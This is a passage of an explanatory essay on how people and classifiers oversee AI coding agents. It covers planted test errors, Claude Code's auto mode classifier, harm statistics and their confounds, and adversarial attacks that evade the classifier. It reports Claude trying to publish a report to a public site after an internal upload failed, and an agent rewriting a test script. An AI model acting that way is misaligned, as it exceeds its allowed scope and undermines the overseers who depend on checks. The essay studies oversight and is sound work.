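To use this procedure for ordinary commands, a programmer would have to write each one before seeing the agent's, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The procedure might still work for deciding whether a command is safe. A programmer and an automatic classifier could each judge the command without seeing the other's verdict, and a colleague could settle any disagreement.

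### Planting known errors

Researchers plant harmful requests to measure how often people catch them, and planting them in everyday work might also help people stay alert. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into pictures of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports use it to improve detection, because real threats are rare, and to identify screeners who miss too many of the inserted images. Regulations in many countries require it.

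Regulations show that authorities expect the method to work, but they don't show how much it helps. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied how realistic the images look and warned that unrealistic ones could make the method less effective. A screener might learn to spot the signs of a pasted image rather than those of a bomb.

The research described earlier suggests that planting harmful-looking requests would help. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's requests is harmful. A programmer who answers 100 prompts a day sees one about every ten working days. Planting two a day makes harmful-looking requests about 20 times as common, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. The software can also immediately tell the programmer whether they caught a planted request, feedback they rarely get so quickly on real approvals. After 50 working days, the programmer will have seen 100 planted requests, enough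 to estimate a catch rate of 75% to within about 8.5 percentage points.

People who expect more threats will probably also refuse more harmless requests. In the earlier calculation, making harmful requests ten times as common raised the false rejection rate of the best policy from 2.4% to 12%. A programmer who gets 100 prompts a day would then refuse about 12 needlessly instead of 2 or 3, and might well turn the prompts off as a result.

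Planted errors also train people mainly to catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A programmer who reliably catches a planted command to delete the home folder may still approve `npm test` after the agent has rewritten the test script.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or more training. They caution that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Once employees know that their score counts, they may look for planted errors and pay less attention to everything else.

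### Handing routine checks to software

Anthropic has moved furthest towards replacing the human reviewer. On 7 August 2026 it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in "auto mode" from 14 August, unless users had chosen another default. A classifier checks the agent's actions and aims to block any that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most Claude apps on the same plans.

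One incident inside the company resembles the programmer's push to a public repository. An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

The main evidence from real work is Anthropic's analysis of sessions from May and June 2026. The company's safety system had already flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

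| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions with serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested (7 or above) | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, but it did not assign users at random. Auto mode was still optional, so people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where the most severe harm can happen. The grading model could also have made mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's ratings against people's.

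Comparing harm rates only among flagged sessions can also mislead, because the rates depend on how many sessions are flagged. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, with serious harm in 12 of each. If the safety system flags 190 manual sessions and 500 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented nothing. If the system flags both kinds equally often, the figures reflect a real difference in harm. Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind.

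Some of the difference may also come from old permissions rather than the classifier's better judgement. Auto mode sets aside the broad rules that many users had written, such as those allowing any Python program, so these programs now go through a check they used to skip.

In its account of the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that the classifier wrongly blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions in real use. Gusto, a payroll software company, reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Gusto's figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks.

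The classifier takes less of the user's time. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though more productive teams may have adopted it sooner. Auto mode also interrupts users less, which gives them a reason to keep it on.

Attackers can also target a classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a set that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. These attacks were built to defeat the classifier, so the 7% isn't an estimate of its miss rate in everyday use.

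### Keeping people on consequential actions

If software handles the routine checks, people can concentrate on the few actions that could do lasting damage. In the earlier example, reading 1,000 prompts carefully added more than four hours. If software sends a reviewer only five of them, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in 25 minutes.

A person's approval adds little if they only repeat the software's check. The testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers had little at stake and no special knowledge of the project. The programmer in charge of a database may know that customers started using it this morning, while the agent and the classifier both rely on an outdated file that describes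 it as a test copy.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from the approval. This would help when a programmer has a deadline and customers would suffer any damage from an error. It also means paying for another person's time, which is easier to justify for five decisions than for 1,000.

The most serious objection to showing people only unusual requests is that people who rarely intervene lose the ability to do it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the cases it can't handle. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. Klein describes a fire captain who noticed that a room was too hot and too quiet because he had been in many ordinary fires. A programmer who sees only five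 unusual requests a month may not know what the project normally looks like.

But clicking through routine prompts is also poor training, because people seldom find out whether their approvals were right. Removing the prompts would therefore probably do little harm to their skills. They would lose more skill by no longer writing and debugging the code themselves, which happens whether a person or a classifier approves the agent's commands. The objection therefore applies more to delegating the work than to automating the approvals.

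Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Doing this for half a day a week, or about four hours, would take a programmer roughly twice as long as spending an extra 15 seconds on each of 100 prompts a day. But the programmer would at least practice noticing when the code does something it shouldn't.
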